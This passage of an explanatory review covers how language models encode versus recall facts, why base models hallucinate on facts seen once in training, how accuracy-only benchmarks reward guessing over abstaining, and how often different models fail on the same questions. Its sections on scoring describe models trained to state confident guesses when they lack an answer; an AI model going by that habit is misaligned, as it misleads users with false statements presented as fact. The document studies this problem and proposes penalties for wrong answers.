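The test for knowledge is stricter than the test for encoding because it requires four passes out of four instead of one out of two. This would produce a gap between the two even in a model that did equally well with and without the passage. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 85% chance for a rare one, and the outcomes are independent. It would encode $1 - 0.05^2$, or 99.8%, of the popular facts and $1 - 0.15^2$, or 97.8%, of the rare ones. It would know only $0.95^4$, or 81%, of the popular facts and $0.85^4$, or 52%, of the rare ones. The rare facts would look almost as well stored as the popular ones but much harder to recall.

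A model that can answer one wording of a question can usually answer another, so the distortion is smaller in practice than in this example. But the 34% for GPT-5 still overstates how often the model would fail a single question about a fact it has encoded. GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 82.9% of encoded facts, and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%. If a user asked only direct questions, such as where Oasis first played, GPT-5 would therefore fail at least one of the two wordings for about one encoded fact in six.

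In multiple-choice form, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions. The result may show less than that, because a model choosing among four bands can check each one in the forward direction. A model that has learned only that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk can still pick Oasis from the list. Either way, the result supports the main claim that the fact is stored in the parameters.

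### Popular and rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared popular facts with rare ones, using the top and bottom fifths by Wikipedia page views. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap for frontier models often exceeds 25 points, according to the paper.

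Multiplying the encoding and recall rates shows that Gemini 3 Pro knew 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones but recalled them no better, it would still have known only 63% of them. So recall, as the paper defines it, accounts for most of the 24-point gap.

The passage might also have helped the model guess facts that it had never encoded. Half of the passages are at least 100 words long, and the selection rules require the text to narrow the continuation to a single answer. One sample passage in these rules describes an American novelist who had won the National Book Award and was a finalist for another prize in 2003. A well-read person could guess the expected continuation, the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. A later step removed facts that Gemini judged too easy to guess. The smallest Gemma model completed only 14%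 of the passages, so few answers can have been obvious to a weak model, though a stronger one would guess better.

It is possible to estimate how much guessing would matter. Suppose a model can guess a share $h$ of the facts it has not encoded, and that these guesses never carry over to the questions without the passage. If its measured encoding rate is $m$, its true rate is

$$e = \frac{m-h}{1-h}$$

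If $h$ were 50%, Gemini 3 Pro's true encoding rates would be 99% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, and its recall rates would be 85% and 67%, respectively. The encoding gap would grow to 10 points and the recall gap would shrink to 18. The two gaps would be equal only if the model could guess about two-thirds of the facts it had not encoded, which seems high after the filtering.

The older view, that models get rare facts wrong because they haven't stored them, therefore needs revising for large models. Accuracy still falls as the number of relevant documents falls, but poor recall seems to be the main cause of frontier models' errors on Wikipedia facts. A few documents may be enough for such a model to encode a fact but not enough for it to recall the fact in other contexts. The older view holds up better for small models. In the three smallest Gemma models, the recall gap between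 popular and rare facts was not clearly larger than the encoding gap. Kandpal and colleagues based their curve on much older models, which probably did lack many of the facts.

Several models can fail on the same question even when at least one of them has encoded the fact. While checking the benchmark's quality, Calderon and colleagues found 237 facts, out of about 2,200, with at least one question that Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 all failed. They removed 43 of these facts as faulty, which left 194, or 9% of the final set. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 2% of the facts, so it must have encoded most of the 194.

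### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and no more than about 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5.

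Six of the models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently with thinking than without it. More varied answers could not explain this, although they could make at least one of a model's eight answers more likely to be right by luck. The Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, produced at least one correct answer more often but were less consistent. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although the Gemma 3 models also differ from the others in size and data.

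In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how thinking helps with simple factual questions. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text with "Let me think", repeated to the same length as the original. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. A single "Let me think" helped less, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text contains. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

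Real thinking text helped more than filler, and it often contained facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts and removed any that gave away the answer. Giving the model the remaining facts, with thinking switched off, recovered most of the benefit. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it was given a list of the first nine. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The list works much like the Wikipedia passage in the encoding test, because it supplies some of the context in which the model probably learned the fact.

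The related facts that a model writes in its thinking text can also be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when all these facts were true, and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference probably arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers.

Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared repeated attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate of attempts containing a false fact against that of attempts without one, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 on the two question sets. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. The effect is much weaker in this comparison, and some of it may be an artefact, because random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. The danger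 of false facts is easier to see with an invented name, since there are no true facts about it to recall.

Reasoning models don't by default reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Telling the models to think step by step improved their recall, though such models don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct also improved recall.

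### Facts outside Wikipedia

WikiProfile can't show how much of the rest of the web a model has encoded. Developers often include Wikipedia several times in their training data, so a model may be trained on even an obscure article repeatedly. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too. Even the rarest fifth of their facts are probably much better documented than the birthplace of someone like Orla Venning, who appears on only a handful of web pages.

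*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions that seems at first to fill this gap. The questions come from web pages that the kind of quality filter used to prepare training data would remove. The researchers searched these pages for pairs that gave conflicting accounts of the same fact, then had a language model write questions about the conflicts. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. The questions cover 402 conflicts, so many of them ask about the same conflict in different ways.

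The instructions tell each model to give every value it recalls from reputable sources, and to say so if it doesn't know. Another language model then marks whether the response contains both accounts, only one, or neither. The last group also includes abstentions and any response with a clearly wrong answer, so it is not a count of confident errors.

| Model, share of all questions | Both accounts | One account | Neither, or an error |
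|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 50% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 15% | 61% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 2% | 17% | 81% |

The six proprietary models among the 32 tested failed to give either account, or made an error, on only 2% to 6% of questions. This doesn't show that leading models have few gaps outside Wikipedia, because the questions were selected for obscure pages rather than obscure facts. Pan and colleagues call the source text "low-exposure" because a filter would remove it, but a badly written page can be about a very famous person. Besides Mother Teresa, the questions cover the death of Marilyn Monroe and the birth year of Frederick Douglass. The researchers also kept a question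 only if authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, confirmed both accounts.

The low scores for giving both accounts are also hard to interpret. A model may give only one date because it has not encoded the other, fails to recall it, or was trained on text that mostly treats it as a mistake. Recall is part of the problem, because allowing GPT-5.6 Sol to reason raised the share of questions on which it gave both accounts by 14 percentage points. Reasoning slightly lowered this share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Without reasoning, the smallest gave 1818 as Douglass's birth year and mentioned 1817 as a possibility, but with reasoning it gave only 1818.

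The number of documents also matters for these second accounts. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a public web corpus. When the less common account had one standard deviation more documents on a logarithmic scale, models gave both accounts about 15 percentage points more often. More documents for the more common account were not associated with a similar increase. They were associated with fewer failures, but also with more answers that gave only one account. These are correlations, and the corpus may differ from the one a particular model was trained on.

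On every question, at least one of the 32 models gave at least one correct account. On 206 questions, or 19%, no model gave both accounts. These shared gaps include questions about well-known events, such as the assassination of Benazir Bhutto. Choosing the best response from any of the models would raise the share with both accounts from 52% to 81%. Some of that gain may be luck, since repeated attempts by a single model would also produce more complete answers.

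Neither benchmark shows how many facts from outside Wikipedia are missing from frontier models. Some probably are, since GPT-5.2 failed to encode about 8% of the facts even from Wikipedia. Li's hardest questions showed that models fail to state many facts, but some of those facts may still be in their parameters. A version of the encoding test built from the few web pages that mention an obscure person could help separate missing facts from those a model has encoded but can't recall.

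## Why facts seen once in training produce errors

A base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained, will give false answers about some of the facts missing from its corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum for how often this happens, which depends on how many facts appear in the corpus exactly once.

The researchers use Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, as an example. In May 2025 they asked three models, none of which searched the web, for the title of his doctoral dissertation.

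| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| Correct answer | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

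All three models got the title and year wrong, though ChatGPT named the right university. They all failed on this question without giving the same wrong answer, since no two gave the same title. The researchers also asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

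### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues first relate generating valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones. In the judging task, half the statements come from the training text, which the researchers assume contains no errors. The other half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$.

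Any language model can serve as a judge, because it assigns a probability $\hat{p}(x)$ to each statement $x$. The rule is to accept a statement if $\hat{p}(x)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of false statements, and otherwise to reject it. Let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model generates a false statement, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the share of its judgments that are wrong (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). Then

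$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which a judgment can go wrong:

- **The judge accepts a false statement.** The model generates this statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, but the statement makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the judging task. It therefore adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.
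- **The judge rejects a valid statement.** Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the judging task. A calibrated model must also devote about 30% of its output to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can fill at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, which is very little if false statements far outnumber valid ones. The rest must be false.

If someone's birthday never appears in the corpus, no judge can tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Half the judgments will be wrong, so the inequality gives an error rate of nearly 100%. This matches the 99.7% error rate of guessing a birthday at random.

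Calibration has an unusual meaning here. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of statements that the model accepts, and let $p$ be the distribution of the training text. Then

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$$

This is the difference between the share of accepted statements in the model's output and their share in the training text. A model can get a perfect score of zero without having learned any facts, for instance by giving every possible statement the same probability.

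Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model gives the accepted statements too little probability as a group, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, so when $\delta$ is large, this simple change would still improve the model. This is consistent with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and later training made it less so.

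### Estimating what the corpus lacks

A model can learn to spell from examples because spelling has patterns, but knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it predict a new one. Kalai and colleagues call facts without such patterns arbitrary. They model each question about these facts as having one correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is independent of the answers to other questions.

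The error rate then depends on how many birthdays are missing from the corpus. Nobody can count those directly, but the birthdays that appear exactly once, called singletons, provide an estimate. If all the statements of birthdays in the corpus were put in random order, the last one would give a new birthday only if that birthday were a singleton. Every statement is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the share of statements that are singletons. The chance that one further statement would be new is almost the same. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

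Kalai and colleagues combine the estimate with the inequality above. For any method of training on arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6 \ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's responses that are false, when each question comes up as often as it does in the training text.
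- $N$ is the number of training examples, each a question with an answer or an "I don't know".
- $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by $N$.
- $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, taken from the question that has the fewest.
- $\delta$ is the calibration error, now for answers to questions.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each answer. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors without these assumptions.

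### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are singletons. The singleton rate is 20%. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The third term is about 1.5%. The bound is

$$\text{err} \geq 0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta = 0.18 - \delta$$

A well-calibrated base model would therefore give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses. This bound is much lower for a smaller corpus. With the same singleton rate but only a million statements, the third term is nearly 12% and the bound drops to about 8%. With 100,000 statements, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

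Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is easy to misread, because the share that appears once, called the singleton rate, is a share of statements rather than of people. If a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are singletons and the other 80 million cover 4 million people with 20 mentions each, singletons account for 20% of the statements but 83% of the people. If instead 20% of the people have one mention and the rest have 20 each, the singleton rate is only 1.2%.

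The error rate likewise gives more weight to people whose birthdays come up often. A test that sampled people evenly would include far more people whose birthdays never appear in the corpus, and a base model would do much worse on it.

The proof concerns errors on facts that never appear in the corpus, and it uses singletons only to estimate how common those facts are. Kalai and colleagues describe an ideal calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses at random among the 365 dates for the others. Its error rate in the example would be at most 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be raised much. Unlike this model, real models lose much of what they gain from a single mention as training continues, so they probably get many singletons wrong too, and their error rate should be higher than the minimum.

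A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It reports that an empirical study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely supports the predicted relationship between errors, singletons and calibration.

### Two models with the same corpus

Kalai and colleagues analyse one model at a time, so extending their theorem to several models is an inference. How often a fact appears in training depends only on the corpus, so two base models trained on the same corpus lack the same birthdays, and each will get almost all of them wrong unless it abstains. If the corpora only partly overlap, some birthdays will be missing from one and present in the other, and the models should share fewer gaps.

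The theorem gives no reason to expect same-answer errors. Suppose two copies of the ideal model guess independently, never abstain, and face missing birthdays on 20% of questions. Both are wrong on

$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^2 \approx 19.9\%$$

of all questions, but they give the same wrong date on only

$$0.20 \times \frac{364}{365^2} \approx 0.05\%$$

A user who compared their answers would see a conflict nearly every time both were wrong. The three different dissertation titles fit this pattern, although a match would have been surprising with so many possible titles.

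The second figure depends on all dates being equally likely. Matches would be more frequent for facts with a few common answers, such as the city where a painter worked.

### Facts that the bound doesn't cover

Singletons can't explain all invented answers. Language models are known for inventing references, yet few publications should be singletons, because authors and publishers mention them on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

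They call this a "poor model" error. Their extreme example is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It is therefore wrong at least half the time on these sentences, however much text it was trained on.

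Kalai's dissertation title has probably also appeared on more than one web page, so it is a questionable example of the theorem. The models may have encoded the title but failed to recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found for many Wikipedia facts.

The assumptions are also open to question. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier form of the bound in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without one of their assumptions, about the probabilities of unseen facts, this form becomes uninformative once the size of the corpus exceeds

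$$\frac{|U|}{K} - 1$$

where $U$ is the set of statements absent from the corpus and $K$ limits the number of facts. For birthdays, the ratio of possible statements to facts is 365, so a corpus of a few hundred statements would be too large.

The 2025 theorem doesn't have this problem, and its error terms shrink as the corpus grows. But it assumes every possible answer is equally likely, which is nearly true of birthdays but not of many other facts. A model that has never seen a person's nationality can often guess it from the name, so it may make fewer errors than one would expect from the singleton rate.

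### Models that abstain

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the bound because the model is badly calibrated in the paper's sense. The training text usually gives answers and the model never does, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound is negative. Kalai and colleagues point this out and conclude that errors are unavoidable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for a general audience, also stresses that models can abstain.

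Such a model is useless, as Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, observes in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*. But suppose a model gives every birthday it has seen and abstains only on the rest. In the worked example, the training text would give an answer in the 20% of cases where this model abstains, so its $\delta$ is about 20%. This cancels the singleton rate and brings the bound down to zero.

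A model can therefore avoid these errors only by abstaining where its training text would have contained an answer. Adding more "I don't know" responses to the corpus doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns how often those responses appear, and that frequency doesn't reliably indicate which facts the model lacks. Developers have to teach the model to abstain in post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

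### How scoring rewards guessing

The second half of the paper is about why post-training hasn't already done this. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing scores $q$ points on average and abstaining scores none. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1/365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

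Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair response that may contain factual errors gets a 5 or 6, and a response that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

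They propose to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer and to state this rule in the question. A guess then earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and a model should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right. With $t$ at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The 2025 paper gives two by mistake, and the *Nature* version corrects it.)

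The *Nature* version adds an experiment that tests four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. The researchers applied a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model, share of all questions | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
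|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed at least a third of the wrong answers, and in some cases two-thirds or more, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who judged by accuracy alone would therefore reject it. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the check raised all four scores, whether or not the question stated the penalty, so the penalty is enough to reward abstention in this test. Stating the penalty also made the models guess less without the check, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

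The penalties can also reveal when models are overconfident. When the penalty stated in the question was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

This experiment shows that a method that reduces errors can look worse when judged by accuracy. It doesn't show that developers have rejected such methods for that reason, since the researchers changed how they tested the models, not how anyone trained them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models even though most benchmarks reward guessing, so scoring may well slow progress but hasn't prevented it.

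Rewards in post-training could have the same effect more directly. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, notes that reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers but not abstentions. Ma and Hewitt used rewards for correct answers to improve recall, but such rewards could also teach a model to guess when it has nothing to recall.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* traces guessing further back, to pretraining. A base model has to predict the next word even when it has no way to know it, and over trillions of words even unlikely guesses are sometimes right. The essay compares this to a student who writes "John Smith" whenever a history exam requires a name. This is compatible with the first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument, but it suggests that benchmarks play a smaller role, because models guess before anyone scores them. Benchmarks could still explain why developers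 don't train the habit away.

If pretraining is the source of the errors, developers could try to change pretraining itself, for example by penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, told IBM that this could have undesirable side effects. Changing how tests are scored is less risky, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that abstains correctly when a test spells out the penalty may therefore still guess in ordinary use.

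## Whether different models fail on the same questions

Different models may lack the same rare facts because their corpora are thin in the same places. To compare corpora, Kandpal and colleagues applied their document-counting method to the English part of BLOOM's training data (called ROOTS), the Pile, C4, Wikipedia, and OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on the website Reddit. This gave them five counts of relevant documents for each TriviaQA question. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each pair of corpora, which compares only the order of the counts. If question $i$ has ranks that differ by $d_i$ in two corpora, and there are $n$ questions without ties, the correlation is

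$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.91 for pairs of corpora that included Wikipedia, and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the other pairs. At a correlation of 0.97, a question's position in the ordering typically differs by about 7 percentile points between two corpora. At 0.87 it differs by about 15, and if the orderings were unrelated it would differ by about 41.

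The size of a corpus makes little difference to how entities rank by number of documents. C4 is nearly eight times as large as OpenWebText, yet their correlation is 0.96. A corpus that samples a tenth of the web will have about a tenth of the documents on Dante and a tenth of those on a minor poet, so Dante still ranks higher. Developers who use similar quality filters will also tend to remove similar pages, which can make their corpora more alike.

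Kandpal and colleagues conclude that collecting text from more diverse sources would help very little with rare facts. The conclusion is reasonable for the facts in TriviaQA, most of which have 100 to 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile, but it is less certain for facts that appear on only a few pages, because chance affects small counts more.

Suppose three web pages give Orla Venning's birthplace, and two developers each collect a random half of the web. Each corpus has a 1 in 8 chance of missing all three pages. The chance that both miss them is 1 in 64, and the chance that exactly one does is about 22%. Real corpora overlap more than two random halves, so the chance that exactly one misses them is probably lower. Still, two corpora can have almost the same frequency ranking of common facts but differ in which of the rarest facts they contain.

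### How much shared failure rarity predicts

Even if two corpora had the same number of relevant documents for every question, models trained on them could fail on different questions. BLOOM failed on about 75% of questions with 10 relevant documents, but another model with the same failure rate could fail on a different set of those questions.

Let $f$ be the number of relevant documents for a question, and let $p(f)$ be the probability that a model fails on a question with that number. Suppose two models have the same $p(f)$, and that among questions with equal $f$, one model's failures are independent of the other's. The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen question is the average of $p(f)^2$, which is

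$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar{p}^2 + \text{Var}\big(p(f)\big)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average failure rate. If the models' failures had nothing to do with each other, the probability would be $\bar{p}^2$. The variance is the excess, which statisticians call the covariance of the failures. Dividing it by the variance of a single model's failures gives their correlation:

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}\big(p(f)\big)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

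Suppose half the questions are rare and half are common. The first row of the table uses BLOOM's failure rates at 10 and 10,000 relevant documents. The second row uses GPT-4's failure rates on tail and head films in *Head-to-Tail*. The third row uses invented failure rates.

| Failure rate, rare questions | Failure rate, common questions | Both fail, if unrelated | Both fail, given frequency | Correlation |
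|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45% | 36% | 38% | 0.09 |
| 89% | 41% | 42% | 48% | 0.26 |
| 95% | 5% | 25% | 45% | 0.81 |

In the first row, the failure rates differ by 30 percentage points, so the variance is $0.15^2$, or 0.0225. Dividing by $0.6 \times 0.4$ gives a correlation of 0.09. Frequency adds only about 2 points to the share of questions on which both models fail. Using more than two levels of frequency doesn't necessarily change much. If questions were spread evenly over five tenfold steps, and accuracy rose by 10 points at each step from 15% to 65%, the correlation would again be about 0.09. For frequency alone to make two models fail on nearly the same questions, accuracy has to change much more steeply with frequency, as in the third row.

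Two models can share many gaps even when the correlation between their failures is low. In the first row, both models fail on 56% of the rare questions because each fails on 75% of them. A user who asks two such models about obscure things will often get no correct answer from either, even if their failures are unrelated.

The derivation assumes that the number of relevant documents predicts failure well. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) supports this, finding that accuracy correlates more strongly with how often the two entities appear together than with the other measures of popularity it tests. But questions with equal counts differ in other ways that affect every model. Some answers are easy to guess, and some answer keys are wrong or incomplete. These differences make models' failures more correlated, as does anything two particular models share, such as a base model.

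### Measured overlap in HalluScore

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) measured how often pairs of models give false answers to the same questions. They put 827 Arabic questions to 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and had people label every response. About 45% of the questions are what they call knowledge questions, such as where the village of al-Tanjara is. Another 16% have confusing wording, and 8% assume something false, for example by asking what year the singers Mohammed Abdu and Umm Kulthum performed together (they never did). The rest include arithmetic, proverbs, superstitions, and questions about the model itself, such as whether it is human. Across all categories, 44% of the questions are worded to mislead.

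For each model, the researchers listed the questions on which it stated a falsehood as fact. They did not count "I don't know" or a cautiously worded wrong answer. Their measure therefore covers only confident errors, not all shared gaps. If $A$ and $B$ are two models' lists, the overlap is the Jaccard similarity

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 had an overlap of 65.8%, while GPT-5's overlap with other models was often below 35%. Alansari and Luqman take this to mean that GPT-5 hallucinates on fewer and more distinct questions than the others.

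These percentages depend heavily on how many errors each model makes. If two models hallucinate independently on shares $a$ and $b$ of the questions, their expected overlap is

$$J_0 = \frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

The Arabic models Noon and Jais hallucinated on 85% and 80% of the questions. Even if their errors were unrelated, they would overlap by about 70%, more than the two DeepSeek models did. To correct for this, one can work out the share of questions on which both models erred, $J(a+b)/(1+J)$, and then calculate the correlation between their errors. For the four pairs of models from the same developer, this gives:

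| Pair of models | Hallucination rates | Measured overlap | Overlap by chance | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B and Qwen3 235B | 61% and 59% | 69.8% | 43% | 0.55 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 65% and 53% | 66.8% | 41% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | 58% and 55% | 65.8% | 39% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% and 36% | 61.6% | 21% | 0.64 |

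The Claude models have the lowest measured overlap of the four pairs but the highest correlation, because they make fewer errors. All four correlations are well above the 0.09 that BLOOM's curve would produce. This is unsurprising because models from one developer usually share training data and methods. DeepSeek also built R1 from V3's base model, so those two are hardly separate.

Similar origins don't lead to a high overlap on every task. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compares the errors of three Llama models. All three failed on 5 of the 14 competition mathematics problems that at least one of them got wrong, but the corresponding share was 6.9% on a set of science questions and 0.7% on five-digit multiplication. (An overlap among three models is naturally lower than one between two.)

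The correction also matters for GPT-5, which hallucinated on only 25% of the questions. Noon's list of errors is more than three times as long, so their overlap could not exceed 30% even if Noon had made every error that GPT-5 made. For Qwen3 235B, which hallucinated on 59% of the questions, the maximum is 42%. An overlap of 35% between GPT-5 and Qwen3 would mean that Qwen3 also erred on 87% of the questions that GPT-5 got wrong. An overlap below 35% is therefore no evidence that GPT-5's errors are unusual.

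The researchers began with 1,153 questions, tested them on the same 17 models, and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. This selection raises the measured overlap because it discards errors that only one or two models made. Its effect on the correlations is harder to predict because it also discards questions that both models in a pair got right. The researchers then wrote another 500 questions modelled on the kinds that had caused hallucinations.

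The correlations combine all question types, and the models generally hallucinated least on the knowledge questions, so much of the overlap may come from trick questions, where two models can accept the same false premise without lacking the same fact. HalluScore is good evidence that related models make errors on the same questions, but weak evidence that they lack the same rare facts. It also doesn't measure whether the models gave the same false answer, which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines for multiple-choice questions.

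### Shared failures on factual questions

PopQA and SimpleQA would provide a more direct test, but no one seems to have published a count of their questions that two models both get wrong. Researchers usually publish a separate score for each model, as in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), and these scores give very little information about overlap. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly with one attempt per question. Each therefore failed on 51%, and the share that both failed could be anywhere from 2% to 51%.

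Counting the questions that multiple models get wrong would require only the models' answers to each question. Grouping the questions by number of relevant documents would then show how much of the overlap remains among equally rare facts.

The closest available evidence is that none of the 32 models gave both conflicting accounts on 206 of the 1,094 ElephantBench questions. If the models failed independently, the chance of all 32 failing on a given question would be the product of their failure rates, or about 1 in 22,000 using the rates that Pan and colleagues report. The expected number of such questions would then be 0.05, so the models clearly have difficulty with the same questions.

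Some subjects were much harder than others. On average, the models gave both accounts for 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, but for only 6.2% of questions about consumer products and services. Pan and colleagues suggest that repeated use of Wikipedia in training exposes models more to prominent people and events than to details such as product prices and vote counts.

Differences between subjects can't explain most of the shared failures, though. If each model independently had a 6.2% chance of giving both accounts on each question about products, the hardest subject reported, all 32 would fail on $0.938^{32}$, or 13%, of those questions. The figure would be lower if some models were better than others but the average stayed the same. Across the whole set, all the models failed on 19% of questions. Questions within each subject must therefore differ a great deal in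 difficulty, probably in part because the less common account appears in more documents for some questions than for others.

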